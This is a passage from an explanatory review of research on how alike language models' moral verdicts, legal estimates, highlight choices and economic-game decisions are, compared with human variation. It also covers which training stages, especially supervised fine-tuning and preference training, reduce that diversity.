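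Some of the widening follows from arithmetic. A model that always gives the majority verdict differs from people by 0.05 when 95% of them agree, and by 0.45 when 55% do. The widening therefore shows that models' verdicts don't spread out as much as people's do when a case becomes contested, but it doesn't show that models get worse at finding the majority view.

Russo and colleagues also used a language model to extract the moral values in each explanation and sorted them into 60 groups. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common values made up 35.2% of theirs. Nine values appear in both lists, so the models mostly cite the same popular values as people and leave out the rarer ones. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

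The contrast may arise partly because the prompt asked models for a concise explanation, while people wrote ordinary forum comments. People also read the original posts, while the models read retellings by GPT-4o mini that removed signs the posts came from Reddit. The gap was smaller within individual dilemmas, where the entropy of the values averaged 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models on a scale from 0 to 1. This gap also widened when people disagreed.

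The models' verdicts became more varied when the prompts included different human values. Russo and colleagues gave each run a few values sampled from those people cite on similar topics, and the difference between models and people on the most contested dilemmas fell from 31 to 5 percentage points. The test was easier because the sampled values came from the same collection of human comments. Giving the models an age and gender did not help much.

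### Reasonable amounts in law

Courts often ask whether conduct was "reasonable", a standard that usually has no fixed number. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked people and language models for numbers on 25 legal matters, such as how many minutes a traffic stop should take. They recruited 500 people but asked about half of them for the ideal amount instead of the reasonable one, so the matched comparison with the models uses roughly 250 people. Twenty-six models from six companies answered each question 20 times, with the same introduction as the people and an added instruction to give only a number.

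The spread of answers differed detectably between people and models on 20 of the 25 questions. The test used to compare them does not show which group varied more, and it treats a model's 20 answers as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The median absolute deviation, the typical distance of an answer from the group's median, is more informative. The paper lists it for 22 questions. The models' answers were less spread out than people's on 13 of these, equally spread out on four and more spread out on five.

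On five questions, at least half of all the answers from 26 models were the same number, so the models' median absolute deviation was zero, while people's was not. For the price of a permit to demonstrate in a park, the middle half of the models' answers were all $50, while people's answers typically differed from their median by $75.

| Question | Median, people | Median, models | Typical deviation, people | Typical deviation, models | Chance that a model's answer is higher |
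|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop (minutes) | 12 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 66% |
| Car maker's profits spent on extra safety (%) | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 17% |
| Likelihood that a polluter pollutes again (%) | 50 | 30 | 25 | 10 | 29% |
| Wait before a criminal trial (weeks) | 6 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 79% |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal (days) | 10 | 90 | 8 | 60 | 94% |

The last column compares a random model answer with a random human answer and counts ties as half, so 50% would mean no tendency in either direction. On immigrant detention, the models varied more than people did but still gave much higher answers, possibly because US immigration law normally allows 90 days to remove someone after a final order. Almost all the models gave 24 hours as reasonable notice before a landlord enters a home, which is the written rule in some US states. In such cases, the models may agree because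 they recall the same law, which is more like being correct than sharing a preference. No rule of this kind obviously explains a $50 permit.

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco suggest that the models lean toward governments and companies, as they do in all five rows of the table. They did not choose the questions to test this, so the suggestion is tentative.

### Which sentences readers find important

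An agent that summarizes a long document must decide what to leave out. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared the sentences that models rank as most important with the passages that people highlight in web pages for their own purposes. Nakayashiki and Watanabe collected 2,523 sets of highlights on 120 documents from the platform of their company, Glasp. Eighteen models from 11 developers ranked every sentence in each document by importance, and the top fifth counted as the model's selection.

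Early sentences attract both readers and models, so two selections can overlap even if neither depends on the content. To remove this effect, Nakayashiki and Watanabe calculated

excess agreement = (sentences shared − sentences expected by chance) / sentences selected.

The chance figure comes from replacing each selected sentence with a random one of similar position and length. In a typical document of 70 sentences, each party selects 14.

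| | Shared | Expected by chance | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 4.1 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 8.7 | 5.9 | 2.8 |

The average excess agreement, as a share of the selection, was 0.040 for two readers and 0.203 for these two models, which are an unusually similar pair. The median over all 153 pairs of models was 0.093, and 28 pairs agreed less than two readers do. Pairs of small models had a median of 0.041, about the same as people. Pairs of older, simpler summarizing algorithms showed no excess agreement, so comparing two automatic procedures is not enough to produce the effect.

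The comparison raises the models' agreement relative to the readers', because each model's selection contains its top choices, while readers who highlighted too many sentences had some removed at random. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe applied the same random removal to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, the pair's excess agreement fell from 0.203 to 0.122, which halved the gap with readers from 0.163 to 0.082. They tested only this pair. If a typical pair of models also lost 40% of its excess agreement, that figure would fall from 0.093 to about 0.056, not far above the readers' 0.040. The evidence that models agree more than readers do is therefore strong for leading models but fairly weak for models in general.

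The models also shared an instruction, while the readers had none. Asking one model to predict what a reader would highlight, instead of what was important, reduced its agreement with itself to 39% of the original level. Agreement between two readers was about 16% of a reader's agreement with themselves, though the true figure is probably higher. The shared instruction explains much of the models' similarity, but probably not all of it.

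This task tests the objection about correctness particularly well because it has no right answer, and readers barely agree beyond what position and length explain. No model agreed with readers detectably more than readers agreed with each other, so the extra agreement between leading models doesn't come from a better sense of what readers find important.

### Stages of moral reasoning

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) used language models to sort more than 600 answers from 13 models into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The stages run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The researchers placed 86% of the answers in the top two stages, compared with about 20% for people. They described the models' consistency across six dilemmas as "near-robotic".

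The human side of this comparison is weak because Kasat and colleagues did not give the dilemmas to any people. Their human figures are round numbers labelled "typical", such as 50% for stage 4, which they attribute to the wider literature and to the Moral Machine experiment. That experiment collected choices about whom a self-driving car should spare and did not measure Kohlberg's stages. They also claim that people shift between stages from one dilemma to the next, but cite no study that measured this.

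A separate problem is that the evidence for the consistency claim, an intraclass correlation above 0.90, may instead show that the models differ. This statistic compares differences between subjects with the leftover variation in their scores. The main text describes one correlation per model, but the appendix treats the models as the subjects and the dilemmas as the raters, which would give one figure for all the models together. In that design, a high value means that some models reliably score higher than others, because identical models would have almost no differences to measure.

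The published averages are also inconsistent. The percentages for the six stages imply a mean stage of 5.12, yet the lowest average for any single dilemma is 5.28. The finding that models mostly use the language of abstract principle may well hold despite these problems, since it appeared for all 13 models and three different judges. But answers in the same style can recommend different actions, so even if the finding were reliable, it would be weak evidence about whether the models make the same decisions.

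### Differences between models and between wordings

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) gives clearer evidence that companies' models differ. Moral foundations theory holds that people's moral judgments draw on distinct concerns about care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Kirgis asked 21 models from six companies to rate how wrong 116 small violations were, on a scale from 0 to 4, and compared the ratings with those from an earlier survey of Americans.

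On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as worse than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less bad. OpenAI's models were especially lenient about disloyalty. Models from xAI and Meta rated breaches of social convention, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone, at least as severely as people did, while the other companies' models rated them close to 0.

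Kirgis calculated most OpenAI scores and the xAI scores from token probabilities and averaged ten replies for the other models. This difference in method is unlikely to explain the differences between models, since OpenAI's and xAI's models ended up far apart despite a largely shared method. The study compares average ratings, so it cannot show how much the models vary compared with individual people. It suggests that assistants from different companies could resolve a conflict between honesty and loyalty differently.

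van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, found much more disagreement than Machidon and colleagues did. They gave four models 2,939 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum that Russo and colleagues used. Two models gave the same verdict between 63 and 77% of the time, with pairwise kappas from 0.32 to 0.62. Some of the difference comes from the five possible verdicts, which included "no one at fault" and "all at fault". The dilemmas were also longer and messier than the 500 short cases, and the models were older than the frontier models in that study.

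The wording of a dilemma also affected the verdict. Small edits, such as an added remark about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as asking again without any edits. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%, even though the conflict stayed the same. Verdicts changed more often in ambiguous cases. Across all the edits, 54% of "no one at fault" verdicts changed, compared with 9% of verdicts that blamed the other person.

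In a further test of models that reason before answering, agreement was 82% on dilemmas where the models rarely reconsidered their conclusion while reasoning and 25% where they often did. Russo and colleagues found that models tend to settle on one verdict when people are split. Both results could hold, because models can disagree more on hard cases than on easy ones and still disagree less than people do. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also identified ambiguous cases from the models' behaviour and did not measure how often people agreed. A direct test would give people and models the same contested dilemmas and the same five verdicts to choose from.

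Sensitivity to wording could make deployed systems more varied, but it could also shift many of their judgments in the same direction. In one dilemma, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea despite her anxiety. When a rewrite replaced his closing question with a statement that he had done nothing wrong, three of the four models switched from "no one at fault" to blaming him.

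The format of the request had an even larger effect. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva removed the instructions and the list of verdicts, the share of answers that blamed the narrator fell from 38% to 9% across the four models. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because another model inferred these verdicts from free-form advice. Still, the same model may treat the same person very differently in a product built to give verdicts than in one that offers open-ended advice.

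## Choices in economic games compared with human players

In an economic game, each player picks from a set of options, and a rule determines the payoffs from everyone's choices. Economists have run the same few games with thousands of people. The choices are amounts of money or simple moves, so they are as easy to compare as survey answers. People often play for real money, while models play for points they can't spend, and this difference is hard to remove. Games that pay players for making the same choice or different choices test something else, because the payoff itself affects how alike the choices are.

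### Typical choices and the full range of choices

In *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (2024), Mei and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 88,595 people who had played classic games on the platform MobLab. The games included the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division, and the public goods game, in which players decide how much of their money to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone. Mei and colleagues reported that the models' behaviour could, on average, pass for that of a random person.

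Their test draws one choice from a model and one from a person, and the choice more common among people wins. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, point out that a model can do very well on this test by always making the most common human choice. Suppose players divide $100 in a dictator game as follows.

| Amount given away | People | Model |
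|---|---|---|
| $0 | 30% | 0% |
| $25 | 20% | 0% |
| $50 | 40% | 100% |
| $75 | 10% | 0% |

The model wins whenever the person gave any amount other than $50, which is 60% of the time, and ties the other 40%. A person compared with another random person wins only 35% of the time, as would a model that reproduced the human distribution exactly. The test therefore scores a model with no variety higher than a perfect copy of the population. The effective number of choices is 3.6 for people and 1 for the model. The model also gives more than people on average ($50 against $32.50), which the test doesn't measure either.

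Current models show this pattern. Saxena and colleagues mainly studied decision models, which assign a probability to each option instead of writing text, but for comparison they also gave five of the games to eight language models from five companies. Several of the language models won more often than people do against each other. Saxena and colleagues also measured how far the answers would have to move, on average, to turn a model's distribution into the human one. Their figures imply that every language model was further from people than uniformly random choice would be, by 8 to 18% of the range of possible answers. Random choice comes close to the human distribution in some of the games because people's answers there are spread almost evenly. The distance reflects both answers in the wrong place and answers that are too concentrated. Saxena and colleagues compared each model with people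 but not with the other models.

The same study included a hiring experiment in which applicants chose between two jobs with different pay and working arrangements. As the pay gap grew, people's choices as a group shifted gradually from one job to the other, because people value things like working from home differently. The language models tended to switch abruptly at a particular gap. Many agents running on one such model might all change their decision after the same small price change.

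### One strategy where people use several

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, had six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek play 50-round matches of rock-paper-scissors and compared them with 90 people from an earlier experiment. Most models used the three moves about equally often, while people were more likely to favour one. These models therefore resembled one another, even though each varied its own moves.

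The result of the last round detectably affected the next move in half of the model runs and for 40% of the people. Among these players, the models mostly reacted to a loss by switching to the move that would have beaten their opponent's. For instance, after losing with rock against paper, they switched to scissors. Many models did this after more than 60% of their losses. The people reacted in several different ways.

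In rock-paper-scissors, the models' shared reaction to losing helped them against one simple computer opponent and hurt them against another. The first opponent usually repeated a winning move, so a model that switched to scissors after losing to paper usually won the next round. The second usually followed a winning paper with rock, which beats scissors. On average, the models finished 4.5 wins ahead of the first opponent but 6.4 behind the second, while people finished 2.0 wins ahead of the first and 6.4 ahead of the second. Results against the second opponent varied widely among the models, with DeepSeek-R1 finishing 20 wins behind and Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly ahead. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025.

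A second example comes from a market in which producers forecast a price. If they expect a high price, they produce more, and the extra supply pushes the price down. del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, recreated an experiment in which six players forecast the price for 50 rounds. Apart from a little random noise, the price was

price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast),

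which settles at 60 if everyone forecasts 60. If all six players expect the last price to continue and that price was 70, the next price is 50.5, the one after that is 69.1, and the swings shrink very slowly. If three players forecast 70 and three forecast 50, the price goes straight to 60. Different forecasting errors can cancel out, but shared ones can't.

The human groups usually settled within about ten rounds, while GPT-4 took 10 to 15 and GPT-3.5 about 25. To compare strategies, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated how much weight each player gave to the last price, the recent trend and the player's own previous forecast. In a plot of these weights, people are much more widely scattered than the models. The strategy the models shared is less clear, because the paper's results section describes all of them as expecting the last price to continue, while its discussion section describes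 them as less inclined to expect this than people. Both models came from OpenAI and are now several generations old. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, found a similar pattern in trading markets, where models' final portfolio values clustered more tightly than people's.

Models may also differ from people in how many steps ahead they think. In one version of the guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 33. A player who expects everyone else to guess 33 guesses 22, the next step gives 15, and repeating the reasoning endlessly leads to 0. Economists use the term "level" for the number of steps a player takes. People vary in level, and their average guess is about 37.

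Teo (2026) argues in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that a model stays at one level of strategic reasoning, which depends on its size. Teo tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in 360 combinations of settings. Some settings, such as a higher temperature, widened the spread of choices but did not reproduce the reasoning behind the human spread. A population that guesses 22 with some random error differs from one in which some people guess 50, others 33 and others 22, even if the two have the same variance.

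Teo also ran a public goods game in which four players each received 20 tokens per round. Every token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each player, so contributing one cost its owner 0.6 and gave the other three 1.2 in total. People typically contribute about half of their tokens at first and less in later rounds. The models' contributions stayed level or rose at every size, even in an announced final round. This may be peculiar to Qwen 2.5, since Teo cites a benchmark by Affonso (2026) in which 25 models stopped cooperating in the last round of a finite game. Testing one family helps isolate the effect of size, but it can't show whether other companies' models are fixed at the same level.

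### What fifteen earlier comparisons have in common

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviews fifteen comparisons of models with people in strategic games and concludes that models are consistently fairer, more cooperative, or closer to equilibrium than people. In equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only their own choice. For example, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma (explained below), compared with 37% for people.

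The three descriptions can contradict each other, which makes this consistency weaker than it seems. The equilibrium of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is not to cooperate, so a model would fit the pattern whether it cooperated more or less than people. There are also exceptions, such as a version of Llama that was less cooperative than people.

The review has even less evidence about diversity. Only one of its fifteen entries, the price-forecasting study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, reports how much the players varied. Most entries list only OpenAI models or don't specify the models. Only two name models from more than one company, and one of those had no human players. Teo worked largely from abstracts and could rarely extract the size of a difference. The review is therefore reasonable evidence that many models' average choices differ from people's, but not that different companies'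 models make the same choices.

### Equal averages from very different players

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Zheng and colleagues gave this game to the same six models and compared them with people from an earlier experiment. In some versions the players knew the number of rounds, and in others they knew the chance of another round.

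| Cooperation rate | One round, stated as such | 0% chance of another round | 75% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 9% | 38% |
| All six models | 16% | 33% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 63% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 31% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13% | 3% | 14% |
| o1 | 0% | 3% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 1% |

In the last column, the models and people have the same average, but GPT-4o is the only model close to it. If we treat each choice as an independent draw, two copies of one model agree 79% of the time on average, two different models 49%, and two people 53%. Replacing many people with copies of one model would greatly reduce diversity in this game, but replacing them with an equal mixture of the six models would not. As in the earlier example of the fixed trio, most of the mixture's variety comes from differences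 between the models.

The first two columns describe the same game, because a 0% chance of another round means there is only one round. People cooperated about equally often in both, but the models' pooled cooperation rate doubled. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as a general tendency of language models to react to wording about the future. However, the two Claude models account for almost all of the increase, and DeepSeek-V3 cooperated less.

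Models trained by a similar method may make more similar choices than models from the same company. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were both trained to reason at length before answering, and in the last column they would agree about 95% of the time. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reasoned before answering, and it cooperated in two thirds of its choices.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) found that models had distinct strategic styles in longer matches. They placed models in tournaments with ten fixed strategies, such as "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. After each of five phases, the more successful players gained copies and the less successful ones lost them. The table shows how often two of the models cooperated.

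| Chance that a match ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

The two models cooperated about equally often when matches were likely to continue, but made nearly opposite choices when matches were likely to end immediately. A test that used only long matches would not have shown this difference, so similarity in one situation is weak evidence of similarity in another.

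In a separate tournament with long matches, Gemini, GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku all cooperated at least 92% of the time. However, Claude was the most willing to resume cooperation after an opponent exploited it, while Gemini was more inclined to retaliate and to exploit generous opponents.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, with small models that are now old and no human players. The 96% figure comes from only the first two phases, because GPT-4o mini then died out. The styles also may not hold across all of a company's models. GPT-4o mini almost always cooperated in nearly one-shot games, whereas OpenAI's o1 almost never cooperated in experiments by Zheng and colleagues. The two studies used different prompts and payoffs, but a gap this large is hard to reconcile with a single OpenAI style.

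More recent evidence also shows large differences between models from the same company. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from five companies in an asset market. High forecasts push the price up in this market, unlike in the producers' market, so players can create a bubble. The asset was worth 60, and a price above 300 for at least three rounds counted as a bubble. In markets of six copies of one model, four models produced a bubble in every run, one did in 40% of runs, and ten never did. Bubbles formed in five of six human groups.

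By these figures, two runs of the same model would agree on whether a bubble forms about 97% of the time, compared with 56% for two runs of different models and 67% for two human groups. Six human groups are too few for a precise baseline, but runs of different models clearly disagree much more often than runs of the same model. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini always produced bubbles, while its GPT-5 Mini never did. Alibaba's models were similarly divided.

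Three of the newer models, GPT-5 Mini and two versions of Gemini Flash, forecast prices at or very near 60. Players can calculate this value from the information they receive, so more capable models might behave more alike in such games because they find the same solution. This would differ from sharing a preference about how much money to give away, since that choice has no correct answer to calculate.

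### What personas and training on human choices restore

Giving a model different people to imitate can widen its choices, but the effect varies greatly. In the decision-model study, Saxena and colleagues described 1,000 real US households to the language models, including each respondent's age, education, job status and income, and asked what the household would do with 10% more or 10% less income. In seven of nine tests of language models (one model appeared twice with different reasoning settings), the answers matched the human distribution worse than random choice among the seven options. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Z.AI's GLM-5.3 Flash matched it much better. The measure heavily penalizes a model for never choosing an option that some people choose.

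Training on human answers also helps. Teo's review cites Kolluri and colleagues (2025), who trained models on responses from past social-science experiments. The trained models' answer distributions were 36% more closely aligned with people's than the original model's were. This improvement covers many kinds of experimental question, so it may not carry over to a repeated game, where a realistic population also needs players who react differently to the same events.

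Decision models are another way to increase variety, although their developers did not train them specifically to imitate human choices. In the economic games, the four most capable decision models were closer to the human distribution than the language models were in 79 of 80 comparisons. But the best of the four was only 2.4% of the answer range closer to the human distribution than random choice was, and one was further from it than random choice. Much of the decision models' extra spread may therefore reflect uncertainty about which option to choose, and may include little of the mix of generous, selfish and cautious choices found among people.

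## Where in training the similarity arises

Models could become alike because they train on overlapping web text, because companies post-train them in similar ways, or because of the settings companies use to serve the finished models. Researchers can separate some of these causes by comparing checkpoints, copies of a model saved after each stage of training. Companies rarely publish checkpoints of their leading models, so most of the evidence comes from smaller open models, especially the OLMo and Tülu families from the Allen Institute for AI. This evidence applies to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini only by analogy.

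### Shared web text

If overlapping web text makes models alike, then base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training, should already assign high probability to the answers that finished models give. Parikh tested this with the census questions. For each of the 96 categories, he took about six of the finished models' most common answers and checked which one each base model assigned the highest probability. This matched the finished models' most common answer in 56 to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. OLMo 3.1 32B had the highest figure.

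In *Is Convergence Inevitable* (2026), Fortier, Chen and West asked base models from three developers to complete metaphors about five topics. With a plain prompt, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B compared time to things as varied as a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt opened with "Sure! Happy to help", as a chatbot's reply might, 87% of its metaphors for time used a river. With the same opening, OLMo 3 7B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B most often compared time to a thief (85% and 76%). All three models most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge, but the most common metaphor for nostalgia was different for each model.

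Pretraining therefore seems to give different companies' models some of the same favourites, which show up most clearly when the model writes as an assistant. But recent web text contains many chatbot replies, and developers may also include instruction-like examples in pretraining. Fortier and colleagues suggest these examples as one reason Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge. Some preferences that appear to come from human writing may come from earlier chatbots instead.

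### Supervised fine-tuning

In all three models for which Parikh could test every stage, the largest change came at supervised fine-tuning, as would be expected if that stage is the main cause. He asked each checkpoint the census questions 20 times and compared its answers with those of the 105 finished models. Lower surprisal means the answers are more common among those models.

| | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
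|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B, surprisal (bits) | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, share giving the census's top answer | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B, surprisal (bits) | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Tülu 3 8B, surprisal (bits) | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

Fine-tuning accounted for 92% of the total fall in surprisal for OLMo 3.1 32B. The model's own answers also became less varied, with the effective number of answers per category falling from about 9 to 2.5.

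Part of this drop comes from base models failing to answer the question, not from their preferences. They often continue the text instead, and their stray words count as very unusual answers. The probability test avoids this problem. OLMo 3.1 32B ranked the common answer first in 68% of categories both before and after fine-tuning, but that answer's share of the probability among the six or so candidates rose from 44% to 58%. The model mostly kept its ranking and became more likely to give the top answer.

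Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, found a similar pattern in 15 random-choice tasks, such as picking a digit. They began the model's reply with one of 100 openings, from a playful drum roll to "According to my calculations, the number is", and collected 2,000 valid numbers for each opening. In the base models of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, the distribution of answers depended heavily on the opening. For example, the most common digit was 7 after one opening and 1 after another. After fine-tuning, the distribution was nearly the same for every opening. Small differences in wording would therefore no longer make copies of a deployed model choose differently.

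Samanta and colleagues also report that the distribution after fine-tuning closely matches the base model's distribution for one of the openings. They found such a match even between OLMo 2's base model and the fine-tuned Tülu 3, which is built on Llama. This suggests a preference learned from shared text, but they picked the closest of 100 distributions after seeing the fine-tuned results. Choosing the distribution beforehand would be a much stronger test.

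Fortier and colleagues tested directly whether example replies can create a preference. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about unrelated topics. The resulting model had clear favourites for four of the five topics, although none of those comparisons appeared in the added metaphors. They then repeated the training with one extra metaphor per topic:

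- If the extra metaphor used the model's existing favourite, that comparison appeared in 48 to 92% of replies, depending on the topic.
- If it used the sixth most common comparison, that comparison appeared in only 1 to 12%.
- If it used an implausible comparison with food, such as time as a sandwich, the model did not learn it.

One study concludes that fine-tuning data can amplify a preference but can't introduce one. Its follow-up undermines the claim that fine-tuning can't introduce a preference, because the model learned an implausible metaphor for time when the metaphor was repeated five to seven times in the training data. Those repetitions made up less than 1% of the training examples, though the model went through the examples up to 15 times.

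Fine-tuning can also change a model's most common answer. The Llama base model most often compared language to a bridge when prompted as an assistant, but the version fine-tuned with the food metaphors most often compared it to a map. A base model may have several likely answers, and the training examples may help determine which becomes most common.

Fine-tuning seems to have given OLMo 3.1 32B a preference for the word "serendipity." When Parikh asked the base model to pick a word, it never gave this answer in 199 attempts. After fine-tuning, it did so 14% of the time, more than any other word. The word appears in only 395 of 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, but a simulated random-word tool in those examples returns it most often. This is only a correlation, and the smaller OLMo and Tülu models never gave the word at any stage. Later training reduced its share in the larger model to 7%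 and then 2%, so not every stage moves a model toward the common answer.

### Preference training

An alternative explanation is that models remain varied after supervised fine-tuning and lose most of their variety in preference training. Liu (2026) argues for this in *The Alignment Tax*, using checkpoints of Zephyr, a model built on Mistral 7B. Liu asked each checkpoint 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, ten times and grouped replies with similar wording. With the base model, no question had all ten replies in one group. This rose to three questions (1.5%) after supervised fine-tuning and eight (4.0%) after preference training.

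Researchers often cite Kirk and colleagues (2024) for the same view. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), Kirk and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference training, made replies less varied both for a single prompt and across prompts.

Karouzos and colleagues found that when the similarity arises depends on the training data. They compared two versions of OLMo 3 7B that went through the same three stages. The Think version, which reasons before answering, learned from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think checkpoint and continued with 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. They measured the average embedding distance between each version's replies to the same prompt on 15 kinds of task.

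| | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr: questions with all ten replies in one group | 0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Zephyr: average number of groups among ten replies | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Zephyr: entropy of the next token (nats) | 1.175 | 1.055 | 0.776 |
| OLMo 3 Think: distance between replies | 100% | 38% | 34% |
| OLMo 3 Instruct: distance between replies | 100% | 62% | 39% |

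The Zephyr results support Liu's conclusion less clearly than the headline figure suggests, because the average number of groups fell about equally at both stages. Counting only questions with a single group misses partial losses of variety. Next-token entropy is better evidence for Liu's view, since it fell more than twice as much in preference training as in fine-tuning.

The Think version of OLMo 3 had lost most of its variety by the end of fine-tuning, so preference training had little left to remove. Further fine-tuning on broader data restored some variety in the Instruct version, but preference training then removed much of the variety it had. The two versions ended up almost equally uniform.

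The studies also measure different things. Liu measured how much a model repeats itself, as did Karouzos and colleagues, while Parikh measured how close a model's answers are to other models'. A model that settled on an unusual answer would become more repetitive without becoming more like the others. Liu's grouping counts paraphrases as different answers, and many TruthfulQA questions have a correct answer that a good model should repeat.

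Fortier and colleagues measured repetition in four OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models on the 100 open-ended prompts from *Artificial Hivemind*. After supervised fine-tuning, the average similarity between replies already exceeded 0.7 for most prompts, and it rose only modestly in later stages. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that replies with different ideas can also reach 0.7, so the small later change is more informative than the level.

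Supervised fine-tuning therefore appears to add the most similarity in the OLMo and Tülu models, though preference training can add about as much where fine-tuning leaves more variety. Preference training does not always have a large effect. In Liu's results, only 0.5% of questions produced a single group of replies from Tülu 3 after all of its post-training.

### Preference training and differences between simulated people

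In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) examined whether preference training reduces conceptual diversity, meaning differences in how individuals understand the same word. They compared five pairs of small models, having each model simulate a population of people. One model in each pair had preference training, and the other generally did not.

In one task, each simulated person twice named the colour they most associated with a word. If colours differ more between people than between one person's two choices, the population contains stable individual differences as well as random variation. Murthy and colleagues scored this gap. Real people scored 15.82, and no model reached that level. Preference training lowered the models' scores by about 0.5 on average, which is small compared with the human score.

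In the other task, people and models chose which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. Murthy and colleagues used the answers to estimate the probability that a population held more than one concept of each word. Among people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference training lowered it in models by 0.08 on average, and only a few of the models without preference training reached the human level.

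The Gemma pair sometimes showed the reverse effect. Some pairs also differed in more than preference training. For example, Zephyr and the Mistral model it was compared with shared a base model but had different fine-tuning. The study supports a modest average effect of preference training, but most of the lack of diversity was present without it.

### How a slight preference becomes a dominant answer

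Preference training starts with comparisons in which people, or another model, choose the better of two replies. In the standard method, the developer fits a reward r to each reply so that reply A beats reply B with probability 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A)). If A's reward is 0.1 higher, A wins 52.5% of comparisons.

The developer then trains the model to produce replies with high rewards while penalising it for moving away from the starting model. If π₀(y) is the starting probability of reply y and π(y) is its new probability, the training maximises

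Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)].

The first term is the average reward. The second is the penalty, and β controls its strength. The distribution that maximises the whole expression is

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each reply's starting probability is thus multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Direct preference optimization, a common method that doesn't require a separate reward model, has the same target.

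Suppose a model asked to name a tree starts with probabilities of 50% for oak, 30% for maple and 20% for willow, and the rewards for these answers are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, respectively.

| | Oak | Maple | Willow | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.38 |
| β = 0.2 | 66% | 24% | 10% | 0.51 |
| β = 0.1 | 78% | 17% | 4% | 0.65 |
| β = 0.05 | 92% | 7% | 1% | 0.85 |

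With these rewards, raters would prefer oak to maple only 52.5% of the time and oak to willow 55%. But with β at 0.1, the value used to train Zephyr, oak's share of the answers rises from half to more than three quarters.

If the rewards are equal, the penalty keeps the probabilities at 50, 30 and 20% instead of evening them out. According to Parikh's summary, GX-Chen and colleagues showed that common settings for this kind of training specify a target with a single peak.

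Rewards can also favour familiar replies directly. Parikh notes that Jiang and colleagues found this tendency in reward models and in language models used as judges. If familiarity adds α ln π₀(y) to the reward and the replies are otherwise equally good, the formula gives probabilities proportional to π₀(y)^(1 + α/β). This is the same as lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to β/(α + β), except that the change is built into the model.

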